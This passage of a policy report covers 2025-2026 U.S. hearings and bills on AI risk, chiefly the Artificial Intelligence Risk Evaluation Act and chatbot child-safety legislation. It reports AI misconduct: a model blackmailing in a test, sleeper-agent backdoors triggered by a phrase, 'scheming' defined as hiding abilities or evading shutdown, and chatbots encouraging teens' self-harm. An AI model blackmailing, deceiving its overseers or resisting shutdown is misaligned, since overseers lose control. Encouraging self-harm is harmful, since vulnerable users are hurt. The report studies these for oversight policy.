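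The test results in Clark's written statement, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), also complicate the contrast. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which refused only four. Two Claude models were more cautious but still refused only about half, 13 and 12 respectively. On a separate set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, DeepSeek's model scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80, so on these figures safeguards mattered most for the American model.

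Beall said the United States was in two races, one for commercial and military advantage and the other toward artificial superintelligence, meaning systems far more intelligent than people. He called the second a race of "humanity against time." In his written statement, Beall (2025) added that this race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China might need a treaty. He left both remarks out of his spoken testimony, where he suggested only a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

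Beall also mentioned that Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, were warning of catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, had warned senators of this in person in 2023, but this committee had no scientist present to question.

#### What the witnesses wanted

Clark asked for stricter controls on chip exports, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, and more federal capacity to test models through CAISI. He wanted the tests to cover both weapons and behavior like the blackmail. Beall asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI. CAISI's new list of tasks did not name loss of control, so both men were asking the government to fill a gap.

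Neither witness asked for licensing. When Ro Khanna, Democrat of California, asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory outside checks, Clark said it was too early. He wanted industry and government to agree on tests first, ideally within a year, and then consider whether voluntary testing was enough. That order has some merit, because a mandatory test is of little use if nobody trusts it. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked senators for mandatory tests two years earlier, and Clark expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months.

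Mahnken was more worried about going too slowly. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," Mahnken replied. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks, but gave no evidence for this.

Clark disagreed. He said seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars, and that so far he saw no tradeoff between safety and speed. Yet when Khanna asked about mandatory checks later in the hearing, Clark said the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible." *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, a Fox Business report, focused on this tension.

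The witnesses also split on the moratorium. Beall thought federal guardrails combined with preemption would be ideal. Clark also wanted a federal framework, but said that without one, states should keep the option of acting.

#### How members responded

Neal Dunn, Republican of Florida, asked Clark whether the blackmail test should worry him. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, whereas people would not find out about the same behavior in a Chinese model. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could act normally for months and later change. Clark said that Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents" had shown that someone could train a model to behave well until it encountered a trigger phrase, and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to check a model for this. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

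He had good reason, because Clark's reassurance depended on companies continuing to publish embarrassing results when no law required them to. In his written statement, Clark took the sleeper agent research to show "a need for trust in AI model developers." The research could just as well support the opposite conclusion, because if tests can miss a hidden fault, outsiders have more reason to want to see how a developer trained the model.

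Nathaniel Moran, Republican of Texas, asked about AI systems that do their own research and development. Clark said you wouldn't want a system to design its successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail you. Moran asked what line the United States could not let China cross, and Beall named the point at which a system can build its own successors. The danger would be the same if an American laboratory built such a system. Jill Tokuda, Democrat of Hawaii, asked whether any country, "including our own," might lose control of one, but she ran out of time and requested written answers.

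Of the 14 members who asked questions, four (two from each party) raised the possibility of AI acting against the wishes of those in charge of it. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history." The claim is plausible as a judgment of the members, since senators' first questions to Bengio and Russell in 2023 were mostly about other things. thezvi still saw too much obsession with beating China.

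Krishnamoorthi presented harm to teenagers as a difference between the United States and China. His staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek for a blog post promoting eating disorders. Claude refused but DeepSeek complied, and Clark agreed that DeepSeek's response was unacceptable. Less than three months later, senators heard that an American company's chatbot had given similar encouragement to test accounts set up as 14-year-olds.

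### The parents' testimony, September 16

Josh Hawley chaired the Senate subcommittee hearing on chatbots. Two of the three parents who testified had lost a son (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, hearing transcript, 2025).

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after months of talking with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. She said the chatbots had engaged him in sexual role play and, when he confided suicidal thoughts, never told him to get help from a person. Matthew Raine's son Adam, who was 16, started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. Raine said ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times over six months, six times as often as Adam did. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said Character.AI chatbots had encouraged her son to harm himself and turned him against his family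 and church. He was living in a residential treatment center. When she sued, the company argued that at 15 he had accepted terms limiting its liability to $100.

No company attended to answer these accounts. Hawley said he had invited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to attend or send a representative, and Marsha Blackburn twice read out her office telephone number for executives who wanted to give their side. The saved conversations are direct evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but are not enough on their own to establish how far the chatbots caused what followed, which was a question for the families' lawsuits. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association said psychologists "desperately" needed more research on long-term effects because the technology was so new.

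Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, brought the most systematic evidence. His group had worked with Stanford Medicine to create accounts for fictional teenagers and record how chatbots responded to them. Meta's chatbot encouraged disordered eating, and only about one in five conversations that plainly referred to suicide led to appropriate help. Torney was less careful with his polling. He first said that three in four teens "are already using" AI companions, but when answering a question he said they "have used" them, which is a much weaker claim.

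Torney's group needed to be able to test products without the companies' cooperation. In later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025) warned that platforms' terms of service create legal uncertainty for independent safety testing. The same uncertainty could discourage outsiders from checking a model for abilities that could cause catastrophic harm.

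#### What they asked Congress to do

Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification of AI products before release, and for families to have the right to go to court instead of private arbitration. Garcia wanted companies to publish their research, and age checks to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the version his son had used. Torney called for age checks, limits on AI companions for minors, legal liability and mandatory safety tests. Prinstein wanted chatbots to regularly remind users that they were not human, and to be banned from posing as psychologists. Amy Klobuchar asked whether any witness favored stopping states from regulating AI, and no witness said yes.

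Doe's first request was close to what Amodei had asked for in 2023. She made it four months after Sam Altman publicly opposed government approval of models. IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots* described growing common ground between advocates of children's online safety and people working on AI safety more generally.

There was less agreement about what had gone wrong. Hawley blamed profit, and he had some evidence. Leaked Meta guidelines had described romantic or sensual conversations with children as acceptable, which was a deliberate choice by the company. But Torney and Prinstein also said that chatbots are designed to agree with their users, and Raine pointed out that ChatGPT would shut down some political conversations but had not shut down his son's. This fits Russell's account of systems pursuing badly specified goals, since a chatbot designed to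 agree with users may go along with one who is in danger. No one at the hearing made that connection. Lawsuits are a natural remedy if the problem is profit, but developers also need better methods and tests if they can't reliably specify how a model should behave.

Senator Richard Blumenthal compared a chatbot to a car with defective brakes. He thought the broad AI framework he and Hawley had drafted might cover the parents' cases, but said the cases demanded "action on its own as a separate issue." Later that month the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which dealt with severe risks from the most advanced systems. Other bills dealt with protecting children from chatbots.

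### The bills on chatbots and children

Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents on chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He introduced the GUARD Act in October. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026, when it had 18 cosponsors from both parties (Roll Call, 2026). Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), and Hawley spoke of Sewell Setzer's death (K-12 Dive).

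Senators John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California followed with the SAFE KIDS Act in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Andy Kim of New Jersey and Jon Husted of Ohio introduced their own bill a month later (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

| Proposal | Lead senators | Main provisions | Step taken |
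|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin | Lets people sue AI companies in federal court for harm their systems cause | Durbin announced it at the September 2025 hearing |
| GUARD Act | Hawley | Age checks; no AI companions for minors; chatbots must disclose that they are not human; criminal penalties for sexual content or encouraging self-harm | Committee approved it 22–0, April 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Curtis, Schiff | National rules on chatbots covering child safety, privacy and parents' role | Introduced June 2026 |
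| Kim–Husted bill | Kim, Husted | Parental safeguards; no romantic interactions with children or encouragement of self-harm | Introduced July 2026 |

The GUARD Act's main provisions would give the families much of what they wanted on age limits and disclosure, but not the testing and certification before release that Doe had asked for. Because the provisions depend largely on the user's age, they would do little about a model that could help an adult make a weapon.

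Civil liberties and privacy groups thought the GUARD Act's wording was too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to a separate proposal, the CHATBOT Act. The title of Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, suggests the group thought the bill would take decisions away from parents.

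In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warned against "moral panic." Ambrose argued that age verification and blanket bans had already proved ineffective for social media, and preferred transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The objection is somewhat persuasive against a ban on companion chatbots, which would also shut out teenagers who come to no harm, but less so against Doe's proposed safety test, which doesn't require anyone to prove their age.

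The House overwhelmingly passed a package of online child safety measures on June 29, 2026, but the package differed from Senate versions of some of the same bills, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) noted. A Senate committee then approved four proposals of its own, some of which dealt with chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

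### Minority witnesses and an informal roundtable

House Democrats mostly used their one witness per hearing to discuss existing dangers. On June 5, Bruce Schneier spoke about the security of government data rather than attacks on AI systems or by them. On September 17, the senior Democrat, Shontel Brown of Ohio, opened with jobs, scams and the risk that automation would hurt Black workers most. Her party's witness, Nicol Turner Lee, also spoke mostly about present harms.

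A party with a single witness has to choose which risks to raise, and voters already know about scams and layoffs. The witness who brought up superintelligence that day, Samuel Hammond, was called by the majority. He cited Clark's forecast from the June hearing, so at least some of what the China committee had heard reached another committee.

Members spoke more freely at a roundtable on April 16, 2026. A House Oversight subcommittee organized the event, titled "Artificial Intelligence and American Power," according to an article republished by Rep. Min's office. Eric Burlison, Republican of Missouri, opened by praising AI in factories, which he compared to *Star Trek*. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails, and imagined that ten years later "the house is on fire." Eli Crane, Republican of Arizona,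 asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction."

Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Ambrose works, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he urged the government to put serious funding into safety research. Beall also attended and again warned about national security. Many members were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company was restricting to selected customers because of its apparent hacking ability. Crane's question was blunter than most questions members had asked at the 2025 hearings. However, the event was a discussion rather than a formal hearing, and it produced no bill.

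### What the scientists of 2023 had offered

Bengio and Russell had warned senators about advanced AI, whichever country or company built it. Much of the 2025 testimony was about a specific rival government or a child who had died, which probably made it more persuasive. The GUARD Act won a unanimous committee vote, while the licensing principles that Blumenthal and Hawley drafted in 2023 never reached one. But most of the senators already largely agreed with the parents. The year before the parents testified, the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which is mainly about social media, by 91 votes to 3.

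The narrower arguments also led to narrower remedies. Controls on chip exports may slow a Chinese laboratory, but they don't make an American model less likely to deceive its developer. Lawsuits can compensate a family and may push companies to test their products more carefully, but they are a poor defense against a catastrophe, because a court can only act afterward and the damage could be far more than any company could pay.

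The 2025 hearings gave Congress better evidence of how models behave. Two years of experiments had demonstrated some of what Russell described, and the families had records of real conversations. But Congress lacked an independent scientist to explain that evidence. When Dunn asked whether he should worry about the blackmail test, the witness best placed to answer worked for the company that had built the model.

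## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025

On September 29, 2025, thirteen days after the parents testified, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI models to join a testing program at the Energy Department and give the testers what they asked for. A developer that refused could not release its model. The bill was much more demanding than CAISI's voluntary agreements, but milder than the licensing the two senators had proposed in 2023.

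Hawley and Blumenthal promoted the bill in fairly familiar terms. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Hawley's office, Hawley cited national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal cited infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned loss of control, although the bill deals with it at length and it was the first danger named in the memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

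### Which models the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) opens with a "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion that has no legal force. It describes AI as bringing opportunities and significant risks, and as advancing toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains." The bill's stated purpose is more modest than its findings. The program would give Congress test data as evidence for later decisions about regulation.

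The bill covers any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same general threshold as in Biden's revoked order. A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model learns from. The six is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

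6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁶

That model barely exceeds the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 0.96 × 10²⁶ and the bill would not apply. Many developers build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. If a trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, it would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The estimate also omits most of the training developers do after this first stage, which the bill would presumably count.

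The bill's broad definition of a developer includes anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, or who takes steps to start a training run for one. A small company that reworked another company's open-weight model could therefore have the same duties as the company that trained it, if the original model was large enough.

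### What developers would have to do

Covered developers would have to participate in the program and, on request, provide the materials it needed. These could include the system's code, training data, weights (the parameters a model has learned), and details of its training and design. The bill also lists the "interface engine" but does not define the term, which may be a slip for "inference engine," the software that runs a trained model.

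Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with both duties. "Deploy" means releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to the system outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. A company that used a model only on its own premises would not be deploying it.

The bill contains no safety criteria, and no clause lets the department reject a model because of its test results. A developer could join the program, answer every request, receive an alarming report and still release the model legally. Some coverage made the ban sound stricter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a developer could not release a model until it met "the bill's required safety criteria," and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described a process of testing and approval. Yoshua Bengio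 and Dario Amodei had asked senators in 2023 for considerably more than the bill requires, and the Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe had also asked for more when she called for outside certification.

Much of the argument about the bill depends on how officials would interpret "participate," which the bill also leaves undefined. If the department decided that participating meant waiting until its tests were finished, it could delay a release for as long as the tests took, and the bill sets no deadline for them.

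#### The fine

A violation of either duty or of the deployment ban would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. Ninety days of non-compliance would cost at least:

90 × $1 million = $90 million

The fine would be a heavier burden for a smaller company. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a figure Marsha Blackburn later used in her own bill as an example of a possible size threshold, it would equal 18 percent of a year's revenue, or 73 percent of the roughly $123 million the company would take in during those 90 days. For a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $10 billion, it would equal 0.9 percent of a year's revenue, or less than 4 percent of its revenue over the 90 days.

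The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, with no maximum and no guidance on when a higher fine would be appropriate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged the fine high enough "to bite even the sector's largest companies." This seems doubtful at the minimum rate, since a very large developer might earn far more than that each day from a new model.

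### What the government would test for

The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. It would offer standardized and classified tests, including attacks by red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors." The testers would have to at least match the jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) they expected people to use in the real world. Where feasible, they would arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. Developers would get a formal report on the risks found, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

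The aim would be to measure how likely each system was to be involved in an "adverse AI incident." The term covers:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, a terrorist group or another enemy of the government will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets;
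- "scheming behavior," meaning deception of the system's designers or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or trying to get around a shutdown mechanism;
- an attempt at any of these.

S. 2938 would create the classified program on loss of control that Mark Beall had requested at the House China committee's hearing in June. The blackmail experiment that Jack Clark described there would probably fall under several of the bill's headings. The clause on scheming gives testers a reason to look for hidden triggers like those Clark discussed with Neal Dunn, although it specifies no method for finding them.

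The act defines loss of control very broadly. The definition covers systems that subvert shutdown mechanisms or pursue goals their designers did not intend, but also any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming." Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when someone asks for 200. This would be a serious flaw in a law that punished loss of control. It matters less in a program that collects data, because the testers could choose which failures to study, but they could still report high rates of "loss of control" that meant very little.

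The clause on labor markets fits less well than the others. A red team can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but a laboratory test can't show much about a model's effect on jobs, which depends on how many employers adopt it and what they do next. The senators probably included the clause because jobs matter to voters. According to Reason, Hawley wrote on X that he was introducing the bill "to ensure AI works for Americans, not the other way around."

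#### Superintelligence and nationalization

The program would also help Congress determine whether AI systems might escape human control, threaten humanity's existence or become superintelligent. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed people at most tasks, and could modify itself in ways that get around human oversight. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the department would develop "proposed options" for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization."

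That phrase drew a lot of attention. A later article, Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, said the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it thought adverse events were probable enough. This is wrong, because the department could include nationalization in a list of options, but the bill gives it no power to take over a company or a model.

#### The plan for permanent oversight

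Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, based on what the tests had found. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and address whether the government needed a new agency or more money. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

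If the department used its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have only 270 days left to test models and write the first plan. S. 2938 also has no delayed start date, so the duty to participate would begin on enactment, when there might be no program to join. The deployment ban has no exemption for models already on the market, and continuing to sell access to one seems to count as deploying it. A court would be unlikely to fine a company for failing to join a program that did not exist, but a short grace period would have removed the doubt.

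### How it differs from the 2023 proposals

Two years earlier, Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a different approach in a one-page framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office. It would have required developers to get a license, which they could do only if they had programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The table compares the bill with this framework and with the reporting duty in Biden's order.

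| | Licensing framework, 2023 | Biden's order, 2023 | S. 2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those making sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses | Mainly those training models above 10²⁶ operations | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Overseer | New independent body | Commerce Department | Energy Department |
| Who tests | Developers, subject to audit | Developers | Government, with outside assessors where feasible |
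| What developers provide | Registration details and incident reports | Reports on training runs, security and test results | Code, data, weights and other details on request |
| Government power over release | Could refuse a license | None | Ban on release for developers that don't comply |

The 2025 bill gives the government less power over release than the framework would have, but lets it examine the models much more closely. An auditor who can run a model learns more than one who checks that the company has a testing program. The bill also has an advantage over Biden's order because a new president could not revoke it by signature, as Trump did with the order.

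The order was stronger in one respect, because it required companies to tell the government about large training runs without being asked, while S. 2938 requires them to provide materials "on request." An energy secretary can't request the weights of a model that nobody outside the company knows about. Officials could close this gap by requiring participants to notify them, but the bill does not require officials to do so.

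The bill omits several other parts of the 2023 framework, including lawsuits by people whom AI has harmed, a public database of models and incidents, and a possible enforcement role for state attorneys general. The lack of incident reporting probably matters most for safety. Daniel Ho of Stanford, cited in Biometric Update's article, has cautioned that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough," and wants reports of adverse events so that the government can learn from what goes wrong after release. The department's yearly updates would give Congress test results, but developers would have no ongoing duty to report accidents.

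The senators' change of approach fits the mood of 2025, when even Democrats such as Brian Schatz were distancing themselves from pre-approval. Gathering evidence first would let senators support mandatory testing without committing to licenses, which the secretary could still recommend a year later. The program also addresses Clark's argument that agreement on tests should come before mandatory checks, because S. 2938 would impose the duty to cooperate first and let the testers work out the details with access to the models.

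### Why the Energy Department?

Biden's order had given the reporting job to the Commerce Department, and CAISI was already part of Commerce. In the statements they issued with the bill, neither senator explained why they had chosen the Energy Department.

There are good practical reasons for choosing the Department of Energy. As Biometric Update pointed out, the department has deep experience in high-performance computing and national security research, and runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers. It also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so it has people and buildings cleared for secret work, which matters for classified tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and is part of NIST, which mainly sets standards and depends on good relations with industry.

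The choice of the Energy Department may also have had a political reason. Senators who wanted mandatory tests might well have doubted that the Commerce Department would run them with much enthusiasm, since it had recently told CAISI to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation. But the energy secretary also worked for Trump, so the department would have been less protected from White House policy than the independent body in the 2023 framework.

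In April 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) made the best argument for Commerce while criticizing the bill into which Blackburn had copied the program. CAISI already worked with frontier developers and the national laboratories, and the foundation saw no reason to duplicate that ability. S. 2938 doesn't mention CAISI or explain how it and the new program would divide the work. A program run by both departments, with Energy handling the classified tests, would probably have been better than one run by either alone.

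### The objections

#### Is it a license under another name?

Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical security, accepted that the bill would not let the department regulate developers. But Coyle (2025), in *Review*, argued that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, made the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation. He noted that nothing in the bill prohibited this. Dean Ball, a former technology adviser to the Trump administration who works at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," as Reason reported.

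Coyle's argument is weaker on the law than on the politics. Agencies need authority from Congress to regulate, so the lack of a prohibition does not give the department a power it otherwise lacks. Congress would still have to pass another law before anyone needed a license. But it is reasonable to expect the program to lead to more regulation, because one of its purposes is to produce options for regulation. Some supporters liked it partly for that reason. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the danger of human extinction from AI, lists among the benefits a "precedent for imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary." Supporters and opponents thus agreed that the program would probably lead to more regulation, but disagreed about whether that was good.

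Ball's "veto point" objection depends on what "participate" means. A developer can't be sure of its release date if the department can hold up testing indefinitely. The sponsors could have met most of this objection by allowing a release if the department had not finished testing within, say, 60 days.

Even without a statute, the government still intervened in such decisions. In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Ball himself then described the federal government as "the most aggressive regulator of artificial intelligence in the world," according to Reason. The dispute was over military contracts and had little to do with safety tests, but it suggests that companies might benefit from a law that defined what officials could demand. S. 2938 would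 do so only in part, because it leaves some terms open.

#### Could the weights leak?

A model's weights may represent billions of dollars of research and can fit on a thumb drive. In its April critique, the Foundation for American Innovation warned that giving the government a copy would create another place to steal them from. Intruders broke into Energy Department systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City site that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

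This is the most serious objection, partly because it concerns the same danger the bill addresses. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a foreign government that stole the weights would have the model without any safeguards. The foundation admits that the companies' own security sometimes falls short too, but a second copy still adds risk.

The problem looks fixable, because the bill lets the secretary request what is "necessary to carry out the program," which "may include" weights. The department could therefore test a model on the developer's own servers without ever holding a copy. But the bill doesn't direct the department to prefer this method, or set any security standard for the materials it does collect.

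Coyle also worried that the bill does not limit how the department shares what it receives, including under the Freedom of Information Act. That act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, so a member of the public could not simply request a company's weights. Sharing within the government is a more realistic concern, and a confidentiality clause would have been easy to write.

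#### No new money

S. 2938 provides no funds. The Foundation for American Innovation called the same program in Blackburn's draft an "unfunded mandate" and pointed out that the department would have just 90 days to build it. Congress often creates a program in one bill and funds it in another, and the secretary could request more money in the required plan, but that plan would not be due until almost a year after enactment. Until then, the department would have to take staff and computing time from other work.

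Underfunding the program would also make the other problems worse. With too few testers, it would keep developers waiting longer if they had to wait for results, and run shallow tests if they did not. Without a budget, it would also struggle to hire red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers.

#### A threshold that ages

The main reason to use training compute is that it is easier to measure than dangerous ability. But Biometric Update noted that better algorithms can make models much more capable without a matching increase in computing power, so some risky systems could fall below the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Specialized models are a particular gap, since Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data and the bill has no equivalent. The threshold could also become too broad as chips get cheaper, because ordinary commercial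 models would eventually pass it.

The sponsors' partial answer is the clause that lets the energy secretary propose a new definition. The new definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution, which needs both chambers and normally the president's signature. This would stop a secretary from suddenly extending the law to thousands of small companies, but the threshold could change no faster than Congress usually acts. It would have been quicker to let the secretary update the definition and let Congress overrule the change.

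#### What supporters thought was missing

The post for MIRI criticized the bill as too weak because it did not require disclosure before training began or before a company used a model internally, and had no plan for superintelligence built in other countries. The post recommended that the secretary's plan cover international agreements and ways to verify them.

The point about internal use matters because a model could copy itself or deceive its operators before any customer had access to it. The bill may cover internal use slightly more than the post suggests. Its definition of a developer includes someone starting a training run, and the duty to participate does not depend on deployment, so the secretary could arguably request materials early. But a covered system is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company could reply that its unfinished model had not yet reached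 that number. Either way, the ban would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

### Stuck in committee

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. Ted Cruz, the chair, had complained in May that even government guidance on best practices went too far, and Hawley was not a member. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming the bill as "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails." But praise from an advocacy group was unlikely to persuade Cruz to schedule a markup.

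Blumenthal was the only cosponsor for almost six months. Blackburn, a member of the Commerce Committee, joined on March 19, 2026 (PRIA bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence as a subcommittee chair to get the bill considered, but the industry's opposition could still stop it.

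Another tracker, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, later listed no action since the referral and two cosponsors, only one of whom sat on the 28-member committee. There is no sign that the committee had held a hearing or markup on the bill by mid-2026. By then, the Judiciary Committee had unanimously advanced Hawley's GUARD Act.

### Title VI of Blackburn's draft

Blackburn also put the program into a much larger bill of her own, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose name is an acronym for a title beginning "Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence". She released it as a discussion draft in March 2026, days before the White House published its own framework for federal AI legislation. The law firm Latham & Watkins put the draft's length at 291 pages, of which the program takes up about twelve, as Title VI.

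Her interest in it was fairly new. Nine months earlier, she had briefly backed a compromise with Cruz that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on frontier models.

Title VI copies S. 2938 almost word for word. The differences are mostly in what surrounds it.

| Clause | S. 2938 | Blackburn draft |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and purposes | Sense of Congress on AI's risks; two purposes | None in Title VI |
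| Definition of AI | Its own | Taken from a 2020 federal law |
| Covered systems | Above 10²⁶ operations; Congress must approve any change | Same |
| Adverse incidents, loss of control, scheming, superintelligence | Defined | Same definitions |
| Participation and materials | Required | Same |
| Ban on deployment | Applies to anyone not complying | Same |
| Fine | At least $1 million a day | Same |
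| Testing program | Within 90 days of enactment | Same |
| Oversight plan | Within 360 days, then yearly updates | Same |
| End of program | After 7 years unless renewed | Same |
| Start of developers' duties | On enactment | 180 days after enactment |
| CAISI | Not mentioned | Title IX writes it into law |

The later start is an improvement, though perhaps an accidental one. The general clause at the end of the draft delays the whole act by 180 days "except as otherwise provided." If the department's 90-day deadline is an exception, the program would exist for three months before anyone had to join it. If it isn't, the deadline would pass before the act took effect.

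Removing the findings changes little in law, but it cuts the one passage that explains why the government should test these systems. Adding CAISI creates the overlap the Foundation for American Innovation complained about, with voluntary evaluations in one department and mandatory ones in another. The foundation also considered the argument over mandatory testing settled because the government had chosen a voluntary center over an "FDA for AI models," but the executive branch made that choice, and Congress had never voted on it.

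*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an earlier outline of the draft from Senator Blackburn's office, went further on frontier models. Besides the Energy Department program, it would have required large developers to write protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also have overridden state laws on the same subject and required companies trying to build AGI to file yearly progress reports. The March draft omits these additional provisions, leaving Title VI as its main mandatory provision on severe risk.

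Packaging the program this way brought it many new allies, most of whom were mainly interested in other issues. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), an April release from Senator Blackburn's office, quoted 23 supportive statements from songwriters, publishers, parents, conservative activists and others. Only two mentioned testing or evaluating models. In one, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, the group Beall represents, wrote of an "urgent need" to strengthen the Energy Department's ability to test the most advanced systems. The other was from the Alliance for Secure AI.

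The package also brought new opponents, because other titles would repeal social media companies' immunity under Section 230 and declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. The copyright provision alone would give almost every large developer a reason to fight the bill, including any that would accept federal testing. It was therefore doubtful that being part of the package helped the testing program. Hawley and Blumenthal kept their separate bill, and in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

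## Federal override of state laws returns with safety provisions, late 2025 to August 2026

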